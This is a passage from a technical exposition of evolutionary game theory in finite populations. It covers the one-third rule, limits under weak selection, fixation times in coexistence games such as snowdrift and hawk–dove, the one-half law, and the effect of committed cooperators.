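2. In most of those steps, an offspring replaces a player of its own type and nothing changes. Payoffs matter only in steps that change the number of A players. The average number of such steps at j is 2(N − j)/N. In a population of ten, it falls evenly from 1.8 with one A player to 0.2 with nine.
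3. At each j, an A player has j − 1 partners of type A and N − j of type B, while a B player has j of type A and N − j − 1 of type B.
4. Weighting these partners by the step counts gives the average mix of opponents over the whole attempt.

During an average attempt, the share of A players among an A player's opponents is (N − 2)/(3N − 3), and among a B player's opponents it is (N + 1)/(3N − 3). In a population of ten these shares are 30% and 41%, and both approach one third as N grows. In a large population, both types therefore meet B players about twice as often as A players, so the average payoffs are about (a + 2b)/3 for A and (c + 2d)/3 for B.

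The count also accounts for the correction in finite populations. Comparing the two averages without assuming a large N gives

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4),

which is the first-order condition with its terms rearranged. Weak selection changes the step counts only slightly, so the neutral counts are accurate enough for a first-order result.

Ohtsuki and colleagues repeated the count for the Wright–Fisher process, in which the whole population reproduces at once. The number of effective steps is twice as large at every j, but the proportions are the same, so the one-third rule still holds.

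Pfaffelhuber and Vogt (2012), in *Populations under frequency-dependent selection and genetic drift*, reached the same rule by tracing ancestry backwards. The core argument needs only three players: an A player, its opponent in the game, and a B player whom the A player's offspring might replace. Because all A players descend from the original mutant, the opponent is also an A only if it and the A player share a more recent ancestor with each other than either shares with the B player. If family lines merge two at a time, each of the three possible pairs is equally likely to merge first, so the opponent is an A in one third of cases.

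### When Nw is not small

The one-third rule comes from the first term of an expansion in w, and it says nothing about how large Nw can become before the other terms matter. For small w and large N, the sum in the exact fixation formula turns into an integral, and A beats a neutral mutant if

∫₀¹ exp{Nw[(d − b)x − (a − b − c + d)x²/2]} dx < 1.

The square bracket is the payoff disadvantage that A accumulates as its share rises from 0 to x. It is positive at first, peaks at x*, and then falls as A's later advantage offsets the early losses. If Nw is small, the exponential is close to 1 plus its exponent, and the integral is below 1 exactly when x* < 1/3. If Nw is large, the peak dominates the integral, however small x* is.

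This sets an upper limit on Nw for each game. In the ten-round game, tit-for-tat is more likely to reach fixation than a neutral mutant only while Nw is below about 95. In the four-round game, where the barrier is 1/5 instead of 1/17, the limit is about 12. With w = 0.001, these limits correspond to populations of about 95,000 and 12,000.

Increasing Nw does not help a strategy that fails the one-third rule. The integral equals 1 at Nw = 0 and curves upwards as Nw grows, so if it does not fall at first, it never drops below 1. Ohtsuki and colleagues state the result in terms of A's basin of attraction, the range of starting shares from which A wins under the replicator equation. The basin must cover more than two thirds of all possible starting shares when Nw is small, and the required fraction approaches one as Nw grows.

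Wu, Traulsen and Gokhale (2013), in *Dynamic Properties of Evolutionary Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, proved a more general version for any fixed N, with fitness equal to e raised to the power of w times payoff. As selection strengthens, a mutant's fixation probability either rises throughout, falls throughout, or rises to a single maximum and then falls. A mutant that is less likely to fix than a neutral one under weak selection therefore remains so under any stronger selection, but a mutant with an advantage under weak selection may lose it.

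*Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) deals with infinitely strong selection. A lone mutant in a coordination game then has no chance of taking over, and the outcome depends only on which side of the unstable mixture the population starts, much as it does under the replicator equation.

### Two ways to combine a large population with weak selection

As noted earlier, the condition for beating a neutral mutant in a large population under weak selection depends on which limit comes first. Sample and Allen define the two orders as follows:

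- **Selection weakens first (the wN limit).** A statement holds if, for every sufficiently large N, it is true whenever w is below some bound. The bound may depend on N.
- **The population grows first (the Nw limit).** A statement holds if, for every sufficiently small w, it is true whenever N is above some bound. The bound may depend on w.

The ten-round game shows the difference. In a population of one million, tit-for-tat beats a neutral mutant as long as w is below about 0.000095. Every larger population also has such a bound on w, so the statement "tit-for-tat beats a neutral mutant" holds in the first limit. If w is instead fixed at 0.0001, the statement is false for every population above about 950,000. Every other small w has a similar population threshold, so the statement fails in the second limit.

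Leaving aside ties, such as a + b = c + d, Sample and Allen's results are:

| | Selection weakens first | Population grows first |
|---|---|---|
| ρ(A), to first order in w | 1/N + (w/6)(a + 2b − c − 2d) | (b − d)w if b > d and a + b > c + d; otherwise 0 |
| A beats a neutral mutant | a + 2b > c + 2d | b > d and a + b > c + d |
| A is more likely to take over than B | a + b > c + d | a + b > c + d |

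The one-third rule appears only in the middle column, and Sample and Allen found no counterpart in the other. If the large-population limit is taken first, selection can favor A only if A earns more than B when A is rare (b > d), which no strategy does in a coordination game. Selection therefore opposes a rare reciprocator, as it does under the replicator equation.

Neither order of limits is correct in general. A real population has one size, N, and one selection strength, w, and the two orders describe opposite extremes of Nw. Pfaffelhuber and Vogt take an intermediate approach, letting N grow while holding Nw fixed and only then making Nw small. They still obtain the one-third rule, so the rule requires only that Nw be small, not that selection vanish before the population grows.

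### One half instead of one third

The bottom row of the table is the same in both columns. The condition a + b > c + d means that A earns more than B against an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy. Economists then call A risk-dominant. In a coordination game, the condition is the same as x* < 1/2.

This threshold is looser than one third because the comparison between strategies gives no extra weight to mixes in which A is rare. Tit-for-tat over three rounds meets only the looser threshold. It is risk-dominant, and with 13 or more players it is more likely to replace defection than defection is to replace it, but it is never more likely to take over than a neutral mutant.

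Economists, who arrived at risk dominance differently, use it to choose between the stable outcomes of a coordination game, for example when two incompatible technologies compete for users. Ohtsuki and colleagues note that in earlier models, where players usually pick the best reply to current behaviour but occasionally make mistakes, play is also at the risk-dominant outcome most of the time.

The strength of selection affects this comparison, although the order of the limits doesn't. Sample and Allen also derived a condition for large N that doesn't assume w is small, which compares the average logarithms of the fitnesses over all mixes instead of the average payoffs. In the game (4.9, 0.1, 2, 2), a + b is 5 and c + d is 4, so under weak selection cooperators are more likely to take over a large population than defectors are. With w = 1 the result reverses, because a payoff near zero when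 cooperators are rare almost stops them from reproducing, and their high payoff once they are common doesn't fully make up for it.

### One game under all three tests

A coordination game from Taylor and colleagues, with payoffs (2.9, 1.8, 2.2, 2), illustrates these results together. Cooperators earn 0.7 more than defectors when nearly everyone cooperates and 0.2 less when nearly everyone defects. The unstable mixture is x* = 2/9, or 22% cooperators, which is below one-third and so satisfies the one-third rule.

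The first-order condition is 0.3N > 1.8. When Nw is far below 1, a single cooperator is therefore more likely than a neutral mutant to take over any population of seven or more. With w = 1, this holds only for a limited range of sizes, which Taylor and colleagues give as 10 to 76 players. Evaluating the exact formula at each size gives 8 to 73, a small difference that does not change the pattern.

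| N | Cooperator's chance at w = 1, as a multiple of 1/N | Defector's chance at w = 1, as a multiple of 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 1.16 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.00004 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Almost 0 |

A first-order formula that ignores this upper limit would be badly wrong at N = 1,000, where more than ten million cooperator mutants would have to appear, on average, before one took over. The replicator equation, which predicts that a rare cooperator fails, is much closer to the truth. At N = 30, the replicator equation is misleading because selection favours the cooperator, though only by 16%.

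Weaker selection raises the upper limit on population size but does not remove it. For small w, the integral condition puts this limit at Nw ≈ 46, or about 4,600 players when w = 0.01.

Which strategy is more likely to take over depends much less on population size and selection strength. Since a + b = 4.7 exceeds c + d = 4.2, cooperation is risk-dominant, and cooperators are more likely to take over than defectors in every population of four or more, both under weak selection and at w = 1. In the long run, a population of 1,000 with rare, symmetric mutations would therefore cooperate nearly all the time, but if it started with defection, it could stay there for an extremely long time.

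### What changes the rule

*Universality of weak selection*, by Wu and colleagues, cites a proof that the one-third rule holds for every process whose family trees follow Kingman's coalescent in large populations. Kingman's coalescent is a standard model of ancestry in which lineages merge two at a time. The proof covers the Moran and Wright–Fisher processes and many others, but not populations in which one individual's offspring can make up a sizeable part of the next generation.

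In such a population, three family lines may merge at once. A triple merger makes all three players the same type, so it never produces the combination that mattered above, two A players and one B. If a triple merger is as likely as a merger of any particular pair, there are four equally likely first events instead of three, and the threshold falls from one third to one quarter. Highly unequal reproduction therefore makes it harder for a coordinating cooperator to beat a neutral mutant. An invader may jump from rare to common in a few steps, so it benefits less from the intermediate mixes in which its payoff improves.

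In pairwise games, the payoff difference is linear in x, so its weighted average over an invasion equals its value at the average mix, one third. In games with more than two players, the payoff difference is a curve and this equality fails. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014), a review of the field, notes that the condition for beating a neutral mutant then has no explicit connection to the equilibrium point.

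Random groups of three are enough to see this. Write D₀, D₁ and D₂ for a cooperator's payoff advantage over a defector when none, one or both of its partners cooperate. In a large population under weak selection, the average over an invasion is positive if

3D₀ + 2D₁ + D₂ > 0.

Suppose that in a three-player game, cooperators gain V relative to defectors if both partners cooperate and lose 1 otherwise. A single cooperator is then more likely than a neutral mutant to take over the population if V is above 5, which corresponds to an unstable mixture with less than 41% cooperators. If one cooperating partner is enough for the gain, V only has to exceed 1, but the unstable mixture must have less than 29% cooperators. An unstable mixture with 35% cooperators would therefore be low enough in the first game but too high in the second, even though the replicator equation gives both games the same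 qualitative outcome.

The underlying condition still holds in both cases. Ohtsuki and colleagues showed that, for payoff functions of any shape, selection favours A if the payoff difference, multiplied by 1 − x and averaged over all x from 0 to 1, is positive. This product is A's growth rate per player in the replicator equation.

With a third strategy, the population starts as a mixture of several types, which a single threshold can't describe. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (2026) gives a weak-selection formula for a coordination game among three types. The formula agrees closely with a million simulated runs, but it gives a fixation probability for each initial mixture instead of a one-third rule.

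**Unusual responses to payoff.** Wu and colleagues examined two large classes of update rule. In one, players compare payoffs in pairs and imitate each other. In the other, players reproduce according to a fitness that depends on payoff. The one-third rule holds in both classes as long as a small payoff difference has a proportional effect on the chance of imitation or on fitness.

The one-third rule can fail when players' response to payoff differences is flat around zero. Suppose a player adopts another's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z³)), where z is w times the other's payoff advantage. Better strategies still spread, but halving a small payoff difference reduces its effect to one-eighth. The terms in w and w² vanish, so the first effect of selection is proportional to w³. In large populations, this term changes sign at x* ≈ 0.38 instead of 1/3. Cubing the payoff difference gives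 more weight to mixes far from x*. For a coordinating mutant, these include the later stages of an invasion, when its advantage is largest.

When fitness is 1 + (w × payoff)³, the result depends on the payoffs themselves and not just on their differences. Adding the same amount to all four payoffs can therefore change whether a mutant is more likely than a neutral one to take over the population, even though it has no effect on the replicator equation.

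The one-third rule can even reverse if payoffs pass through another function before selection acts on them. In *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018), the outcome depends on the sign of one coefficient of that function. If the coefficient is positive, the usual rule holds. If it is negative, A is more likely to fix than a neutral mutant when x* is above one third. If it is zero, higher-order terms determine the outcome.

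All these results assume that the population size N is constant. Simulations in *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) show that in a growing population, stronger selection can raise a mutant's chance of taking over even when x* is one third or more.

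## The snowdrift game: how long a predicted mixture lasts

A snowdrift blocks a road, with one driver stuck on each side. Clearing the road takes 1 unit of effort and gives each driver a benefit of 1.5. If both shovel, they split the effort. If only one shovels, that driver does all the work and the other still gets the benefit. If neither does, both get nothing. The payoffs are therefore (1, 0.5, 1.5, 0). A driver does better to shovel if the other won't (0.5 rather than 0) and to refuse if the other will (1.5 rather than 1).

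Each strategy therefore does better when rare, which makes this a coexistence game. Under the replicator equation, a population that starts with both strategies converges to x* = 1/2 and stays there. A finite population without mutation eventually loses one of them, even though selection pushes it back whenever it strays from the mixture. The longer this loss takes, the more useful the replicator equation is, and it can take only a hundred generations or more time than any real population could exist.

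### How fixation times grow with population size

Antal and Scheuring worked out how the fixation time grows in large populations when fitness equals payoff (w = 1). The last column of the table ignores constant factors, so it gives only orders of magnitude.

| Game | Growth in steps | Generations at N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance or coordination | N ln N | 14 |
| Equal payoffs against one kind of partner only (a = c or b = d) | N^(3/2) | 1,000 |
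| Equal payoffs against both (a = c and b = d) | N² | 1,000,000 |
| Coexistence | √N × e^(constant × N) | Astronomically many |

Fixation is fast in dominance and coordination games, where at least one strategy is stable once everybody uses it. It takes roughly N ln N steps. The logarithm comes from the beginning and end of a takeover, when few players use one of the strategies. If only j players use it, most steps replace a player with another of the same kind, and their number changes about once every N/j steps. Adding up N/j over all j gives the total.

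The power 3/2 applies on the boundaries between types of game. If a = c and b > d, for instance, cooperators have an advantage that shrinks to zero as their share approaches 100%. Once only about √N defectors remain, selection against them is too weak to matter. Eliminating them by chance takes about √N generations, or N^(3/2) steps.

In both coordination and coexistence games, a successful mutant must spread against selection at some point, but the games' fixation times differ greatly because of what happens when a mutant strategy falls back. In a coordination game, it usually dies out, so the fixation time covers only the rare successes, which are quick. In a coexistence game, it returns to the mixture and can spread again from there, so the fixation time includes all the failed rises before the successful one.

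The game (1, 4, 3, 1), for example, has a stable mixture of 60% cooperators. At w = 1, ten extra players make its fixation time roughly eight times as long.

**Exceptions in smaller populations.** Antal and Scheuring also evaluated the exact formula at finite sizes. There they called fixation slow if it takes longer than the neutral N(N − 1) steps, whereas "slow" otherwise means that fixation time grows exponentially with N. Near the boundaries between types of game, the large-N results can be misleading by either definition. In the games (a, 4, 3, 1), raising a towards 3 weakens the selection that protects the last defectors. Exponential growth then appears only in larger populations, and fixation in small ones can be faster than neutral. At a = 2.9, the population must grow by several thousand players, instead of ten, for the fixation time to become eight times as long. The opposite exception,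 slow takeovers in dominance games, was discussed earlier.

They then tried about 50,000 random payoff matrices at each population size from 2 to 100, and three regularities held throughout:

- In coordination games, fixation never took longer than neutral.
- The same was true whenever neither strategy's lone mutants earned more than the residents.
- If both strategies were more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, fixation was never faster than neutral.

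Antal and Scheuring offer these as conjectures. The second implies that when tit-for-tat replaces constant defection in a population of suitable size, it does so quickly. The third covers the coexistence game (1.9, 1.1, 2, 1), in which Taylor and colleagues found that a mutant of either strategy is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant. Selection in this game helps a new mutant get established but then delays its takeover.

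### The barrier around the mixture

With weaker selection, the exponent has a simple form, which takes five steps to derive. Let K = (b − d) + (c − a), the sum of each strategy's advantage when it is rare.

1. **Payoffs.** In a large population, a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's is K(x* − x). Selection therefore works like a spring, pulling the population back harder the further it strays from x*.
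2. **Steps up and down.** For small w, the number of cooperators is more likely to rise than to fall by a factor of about 1 + wK(x* − x), which is close to e^(wK(x* − x)).
3. **Time spent at each mix.** As long as the mixture lasts, the population goes from i to i + 1 cooperators about as often as it goes back. The ratio of the times it spends at those two numbers is therefore roughly the factor from step 2.
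4. **Adding up.** Multiplying these factors from x* out to another share x gives e^(−wNK(x − x*)²/2). The time spent at each share follows a bell curve around x*, with a standard deviation of 1/√(wNK).
5. **The way out.** To end the mixture, the population must reach all defectors, at a distance of x*, or all cooperators, at a distance of 1 − x*. The nearer end is exponentially easier to reach, so it determines the waiting time.

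The fixation time therefore grows roughly as

exp[wNK · min(x*, 1 − x*)²/2].

Mobilia and Assaf (2009), in *Fixation in Evolutionary Games under Non-Vanishing Selection*, derived the same exponent more rigorously with the WKB approximation, a method from physics for estimating the probability of very rare events. Their exponent is Nw(b − d)²/2K for reaching all defectors and Nw(c − a)²/2K for reaching all cooperators, and the smaller of the two determines the overall time. These match the earlier version because b − d equals Kx* and c − a equals K(1 − x*). They also found a factor of √N in front of the exponential.

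Setting the exponent to 1 gives the selection strength near which slow fixation sets in:

w = 2/[N · K · min(x*, 1 − x*)²].

At this point the nearer end is about 1.4 standard deviations from x*, so ordinary fluctuations often reach it. The threshold is only a rough guide because the exponential formula strictly applies when w is much larger than 1/N but still small. Below the threshold, the population drifts across the whole range and selection delays the outcome only slightly. Above it, the population spends most of its time near x*, and each increase in N multiplies the mixture's expected lifetime.

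The threshold falls as N grows, so for any fixed positive w, a coexistence game has slow fixation once N is large enough. At any given N, the mixture is still short-lived if selection is sufficiently weak. A similar threshold arises with committed cooperators, the subject of the next section.

### Two snowdrift games

Suppose the benefit of a clear road falls from 1.5 to 1.1 while the cost of clearing it stays at 1. The payoffs become (0.6, 0.1, 1.1, 0). The replicator equation still predicts a permanent mixture, but with one cooperator in six players instead of one in two.

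| | Benefit 1.5 | Benefit 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's advantage when rare, b − d | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Defector's advantage when rare, c − a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| K | 1 | 0.6 |
| x* | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Threshold for slow fixation | w ≈ 8/N | w ≈ 120/N |
| Population at the threshold when w = 0.1 | 80 | 1,200 |
| Exponential factor at w = 0.1, N = 100 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Exponential factor at w = 0.1, N = 1,000 | 270,000 | 2.3 |
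| Exponential factor at w = 0.1, N = 10,000 | About 10⁵⁴ | About 4,200 |

Cutting the benefit by about a quarter raises the threshold fifteenfold, mostly because the mixture x* is then only a third as far from the all-defector state, and the formula squares this distance. A population of 1,000 with w = 0.1 is therefore well within the slow regime in the high-benefit game but just below the threshold in the low-benefit game.

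The low-benefit mixture doesn't exist in very small populations. Players don't play against themselves, so in both of these games the two strategies earn the same when there are Nx* − 1 cooperators. With a benefit of 1.1 and 12 players, that is exactly one cooperator. In smaller populations, defectors earn more at every mix, and the game works like a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The exponential factors are approximations, and they are not multiples of the neutral time. They omit the √N and other factors that depend on w and the payoffs. For the high-benefit game at w = 0.1, a fuller calculation starting from equal numbers gives these mean times until one strategy is gone:

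| N | Without selection | With w = 0.1 | Ratio | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 generations | About 105 generations | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 693 generations | About 3.8 million generations | 5,500 | 270,000 |

The exponential factor overstates the delay by a factor of about 50 at N = 1,000, but it correctly predicts that the mixture becomes long-lasting somewhere between 100 and 1,000 players. A population of 100 loses one of its strategies only slightly later than it would by chance alone. For a population of 1,000, the permanent mixture predicted by the replicator equation describes the population well over almost any period of practical interest.

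The exponent also becomes less accurate as selection strengthens, because the derivation ignores terms of order Nw². At N = 1,000 and w = 0.1, using the full fitness values instead of the small-w approximation changes the exponent for losing the cooperators from 12.5 to 13.3 and the exponent for losing the defectors from 12.5 to 12.4. Mobilia and Assaf found that a common simplification, which treats the fluctuations as ordinary diffusion around x*, is accurate only when w is much smaller than 1/√N. Its errors grow exponentially for stronger selection. Their method, which uses the full fitness values, agreed closely with numerical solutions at selection strengths such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

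### Where the weak-selection formula stops working

Altrock and Traulsen approached the same question from the opposite extreme, starting with no selection and adding the first-order effect of w. In their formula, introduced earlier, a coexistence game adds a fraction of about KNw/36 to the time a successful single mutant needs to take over, and this delay grows linearly from zero as w increases.

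A linear formula can approximate exponential growth only over a short range. Altrock and Traulsen's numerical examples suggest that the expansion holds up to selection strengths of order 1/N, and the threshold for slow fixation also scales as 1/N. In the high-benefit game with w = 0.1 and N = 100, the formula predicts a time 28% longer than the neutral one, while the actual time is about 40% longer. At N = 1,000, it predicts 3.8 times the neutral time, while the actual time is about 3,800 times the neutral time.

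A first-order result for fixation times is thus safe in a coexistence game only if Nw is small.

### What happens before the mixture ends

Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, describe the process above the threshold in two stages. The population first settles into a long-lived state near x*, and much later a rare large fluctuation leaves it with only cooperators or only defectors. By then its starting composition no longer has any effect, so the chance that the mixture ends in the next generation does not depend on how long it has already lasted. The probability that the mixture still exists after time t is therefore e^(−t/τ), where τ is its mean lifetime.

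For the high-benefit game at N = 1,000 and w = 0.1, the two stages are far apart in time. Near x*, selection removes about 63% of any deviation every 40 generations. The number of cooperators then fluctuates around 500 with a standard deviation of about 100, whereas the replicator equation predicts a constant value. The mixture lasts 3.8 million generations on average, so the chance that it ends within the first 10,000 is about 0.3%. At N = 100 the stages overlap, because the mixture lasts 105 generations on average, less than three times the 40 generations that selection takes to remove 63% of a deviation.

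A population that starts with a single cooperator may never reach the mixture, because the cooperator's descendants usually die out while they are rare, as a dominant mutant's do. In this game at w = 0.1, cooperators get established in a large population only about 5% of the time, and the mixture's long lifetimes apply only to those cases.

### Which strategy wins in the end

In a large population, one strategy is usually almost certain to win, and the starting point hardly affects which one. Chalub and Souza (2014), in *Fixation in large populations*, showed that under weak selection with a large Nw, cooperators almost always win if their stable share, x*, is clearly above one half, and defectors almost always win if it is clearly below. They call this the one-half law. A stable share of 45% cooperators therefore does not mean that the population has about a 45% chance of ending up all-cooperative.

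The bell curve shows why. The population is much more likely to reach the nearer end first, and a small difference in distance makes a large difference in probability. Comparing the two exits gives the odds that cooperators eventually take over from the mixture:

[(1 − x*)/x*] × exp[wNK(x* − 1/2)].

Chalub and Souza illustrated the law with a population of 1,000 and a setting equivalent to wK = 0.1. For those values the formula gives:

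| Stable share of cooperators, x* | Chance that cooperators finally win |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.8% |
| 48% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 87% |
| 55% | 99.2% |

The range of x* over which both outcomes are likely shrinks in proportion to 1/(wNK), so at N = 10,000 with the same selection strength it is a tenth as wide. A mixture with 48% cooperators would then almost always end in defection, though only after an extremely long time.

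The condition for risk dominance, a + b > c + d, also depends on which side of one half x* falls. In a coexistence game, a + b − c − d equals K(2x* − 1), so cooperators meet the condition when x* is above one half. In a coordination game, they meet it when x* is below one half, because there x* is a barrier they must cross rather than the mixture they leave from.

The law also requires selection to be weak enough that Nw² is small. Otherwise the outcome depends on the absolute size of the payoffs as well as their differences. Chalub and Souza give an example with x* = 3/4 in which cooperators are almost certain to take over a large population. Subtracting 10 from every payoff doesn't change the stable mixture of the replicator equation, but it makes cooperators almost certain to die out.

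The high-benefit snowdrift game shows a milder version of this. Its mixture lies at one half, so the law predicts that cooperators and defectors are equally likely to win. At w = 0.1, however, cooperators win about 66% of the time in a population of 1,000 and more than 99.9% of the time in one of 10,000. As in the first game at w = 1, a payoff difference has a larger effect when cooperators are few and average fitness is low. Selection therefore favors the last cooperators slightly more strongly than the last defectors, and the effect of this difference grows with population size.

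### Does the Moran process converge to the replicator equation?

Textbooks and applied papers often say that it does. In *Discrete Event Population Updates*, Knight, Palmer-Liyu and Hutton (2026) use both models to study how people choose between queues. They call evolutionary stability in infinite populations and fixation probability in finite ones "asymptotically consistent", on the grounds that the Moran process converges to the replicator equation as the population grows.

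*Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, a later paper by Chalub and Souza that they revised in July 2026, contains a result that seems to contradict this. It asks whether the two models agree about the long run, judged by fixation probability. The test works as follows:

- Let N grow while w shrinks more slowly than 1/N, so that Nw also grows and selection outweighs chance.
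- For each starting share, note where the replicator equation ends up and what the probability of a cooperator takeover tends to.
- The models are compatible if each end point of the replicator equation corresponds to one takeover probability: 0 for all defectors, 1 for all cooperators, and something strictly in between for a mixture.

Dominance games and coordination games pass the test. In coordination games, the takeover probability jumps from 0 to 1 at the unstable mixture, where it equals one half. Two-player coexistence games pass only if x* = 1/2. For any other x*, the replicator equation predicts a mixture, but the takeover probability tends to 0 or 1 from every mixed starting population, as it would in a dominance game.

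Both claims are correct, because they concern different time scales. The convergence result covers a fixed period of time as the population size increases. The larger the population, the closer the random path stays to the solution of the replicator equation over that period, and in a large enough population the eventual takeover happens after the period ends. The compatibility result concerns the outcome after the takeover at each population size, and the limit of that outcome as the population grows. In the game with 45% cooperators, a large population can follow the replicator equation for millions of generations and still be almost certain to end in defection.

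Convergence does not imply that the two models give the same results for fixation. Knight and colleagues' wording links the two ideas, but that inference generally fails for coexistence games.

For any fixed w above zero and any x* strictly between 0 and 1, the lifetimes derived above increase with population size. The paper suggests that lasting mixtures may be rare except in populations of intermediate size, and that this may help explain why large populations have far less genetic diversity than neutral theory predicts (Lewontin's paradox). The compatibility result does not establish this, because it is about which strategy wins, and the paper states that it does not focus on how the models develop over time. A calculation in the paper at N = 100 finds that mixtures are shorter-lived when x* is away from one half. The barrier formula predicts this, since min(x*, 1 − x*) is then smaller,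 but the lifetime still grows exponentially with N, at a slower rate.

Games with more players can restore compatibility, which requires the cooperators' payoff advantage to average zero over all shares from 0 to 1, so that neither end is easier to reach. In a two-player game the advantage is a straight line, so its average is zero only if it crosses zero at one half. With three players the advantage can be a curve, which allows a zero average for any x* between one third and two thirds. As x* moves closer to 0 or 1, the required number of players grows without limit.

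### The dispute over hawk–dove simulations

Biologists know the coexistence game best as a contest between hawks, which fight over a resource, and doves, which give way. Before most of the formulas above existed, researchers disputed whether simulations of this game had refuted the infinite-population theory.

Fogel, Fogel and Andrews (1997), in *On the instability of evolutionary stable strategies*, argued that two of the theory's assumptions, an infinite population and payoffs that appear only as averages, are unrealistic in nature. In their group's simulations, finite populations departed from the predicted mixture by statistically significant amounts, and they concluded that evolutionary game theory loses its predictive power in finite populations. Ficici and Pollack later re-analysed the game in *Effects of Finite Populations on Evolutionary Stable Strategies*.

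In this version, a hawk earns 50 against a dove and loses 25 against another hawk, while a dove earns 15 against another dove and nothing against a hawk. With doves as the cooperators, the payoffs are (15, 0, 50, −25), and the replicator equation predicts that 7/12 of the population, or 58.3%, will be hawks.

A statistically significant departure from 58.3% is weak evidence against the theory, because finite-population theory predicts one too. In a population of 100 where no one plays against themselves, hawks and doves earn the same when there are 59 hawks, not 58.3. Chance adds a further shift, because fewer steps change the population when one strategy is rare. The population therefore stays longer at lopsided mixes, which moves the average share of hawks slightly towards the nearer extreme, 100%. These shifts shrink as N grows, but a long simulation can detect even small ones. The size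 of the departure is therefore a better guide to the theory's usefulness than its statistical significance.

Fogel and colleagues had a stronger point about stability, because the mixture does collapse in a small enough population. How small depends partly on a constant added to the payoffs, which has no effect on the replicator equation. Fitness in the Moran process cannot be negative, so a simulation based on that process has to add a constant to every payoff to offset the hawk–dove game's payoff of −25. According to the barrier formula, adjusted for average fitness, fixation becomes slow at about 20 players if the constant is 100 and at about 190 if it is 1,000. With 100 players, the mixture would therefore be long-lasting if the constant were 100 but short-lived if it were 1,000.

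## A fixed minority of committed cooperators

A committed cooperator, often called a zealot in the literature, cooperates whatever the payoff and never changes strategy. As long as one is present, other players can copy it, so defection can never take over permanently. A finite population therefore always ends up fully cooperative, even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas an infinite population may never do so. The open question is how long a finite population takes.

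### The infinite population

Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, added committed cooperators to an infinite population of ordinary players and suggested that such people exist in military service and team sports. Let m be the number of committed cooperators per ordinary player. When m = 0.1, one in eleven players is a committed cooperator. At each step, a randomly chosen ordinary player copies someone from the whole population, and fitter players are more likely to be copied.

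The game is a simple Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs (1, 0, T, 0). Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T against a cooperator, with T above 1, and nobody earns anything against a defector. Let x be the share of cooperators among the ordinary players, and let f and g be the fitness of cooperators and defectors. Apart from a factor that only sets the speed,

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f − g) + m(1 − x)f.

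The first term is the replicator equation. The second is the rate at which defectors copy committed players, and no opposite term offsets it because committed players never copy anyone.

To see whether everyone ends up cooperating, suppose that only a few ordinary defectors are left.

1. Nearly all partners cooperate, so a cooperator has a fitness of 1 and a defector has a fitness of 1 + w(T − 1).
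2. A defector that updates can copy any cooperator, ordinary or committed. There are 1 + m of these per ordinary player.
3. Only the ordinary cooperators can copy a defector.
4. Defectors therefore decline if 1 + m is larger than 1 + w(T − 1).

Rearranged, this is Masuda's condition for full cooperation:

T < 1 + m/w.

Checking the growth rate per defector at x = 1 is enough. The rate is a concave function of x and is positive at x = 0, so if it is also positive at x = 1, it is positive everywhere between.

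Weaker selection helps cooperation because it shrinks the defectors' advantage, w(T − 1), without shrinking the effect of the committed players. With no selection, the committed players would still convert everybody, since others copy them and they never copy anyone. In the ordinary replicator equation w only sets the speed of change, but here it sets the balance between the defectors' advantage and the committed players' effect, so it affects the outcome even in an infinite population.

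If T is above the limit, the population settles at a stable mixture instead. For example, when T = 2.5 and m = 0.1, only 6.7% of the ordinary players cooperate in the long run if w = 1. If w = 0.1, 80% do, although defecting against a cooperator still yields 2.5 times the payoff of cooperating.

Masuda also tried the snowdrift game from the previous section, with payoffs (1, 0.5, 1.5, 0). Without committed players, its mixture contains 50% cooperators. Committed cooperators raised that share well above half over a wide range of settings, particularly at w = 0.1.

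### The finite population

Nakajima and Masuda (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, analysed the same process with N ordinary players and M = mN committed cooperators, for any payoffs (a, b, c, d). They measured the mean time to full cooperation from the worst starting point, where every ordinary player defects. One generation is again N steps.

Whether the number of cooperators tends to rise or fall depends, in a large population with w = 1, on the sign of

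F(x) = (x + m)[a(x + m) + b(1 − x)] − x[c(x + m) + d(1 − x)].

The first product measures how often defectors copy cooperators, and the second how often cooperators copy defectors. With positive payoffs F is above zero at x = 0, because the committed players always convert somebody. That leaves three regimes:

| Regime | Shape of F | Infinite population | Time to full cooperation, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
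| Takeover | Positive at every mix | Everyone cooperates | N ln N |
| Mixture | Falls below zero and stays there up to x = 1 | Settles at a stable mixture | √N × e^(γN) |
| Two outcomes | Below zero only in a middle range | Settles at a mixture with few cooperators or at full cooperation, depending on the start | √N × e^(γN) |

The takeover regime is as fast as the earlier dominance games, and for the same reason. In the mixture regime, which occurs whenever c is larger than (1 + m)a, the population hovers around the stable mixture until a rare fluctuation carries it to full cooperation. The constant γ is positive and depends on the payoffs, m and w.

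The regime with two outcomes is typical of coordination games with too few committed players. Nakajima and Masuda illustrate it with the payoffs (1, 0, 0, 1), 200 ordinary players and 40 committed ones. The number of ordinary cooperators first hovers around 20. If it happens to rise above about 40, cooperation tends to spread by itself and quickly take over. A population that starts with more than 40 ordinary cooperators usually skips the slow phase around 20.

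Without committed players, a population playing either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the coordination game quickly becomes uniform, and one that starts with all defectors usually ends that way. Committed cooperators prevent this quick outcome. If there are too few of them relative to the strength of selection, the population instead stays for a long time in a state where most ordinary players may defect.

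### The threshold w_c

Selection strength enters by replacing each payoff with 1 − w + w times that payoff. Substituting this into F gives

w F(x) + (1 − w) m(1 + m).

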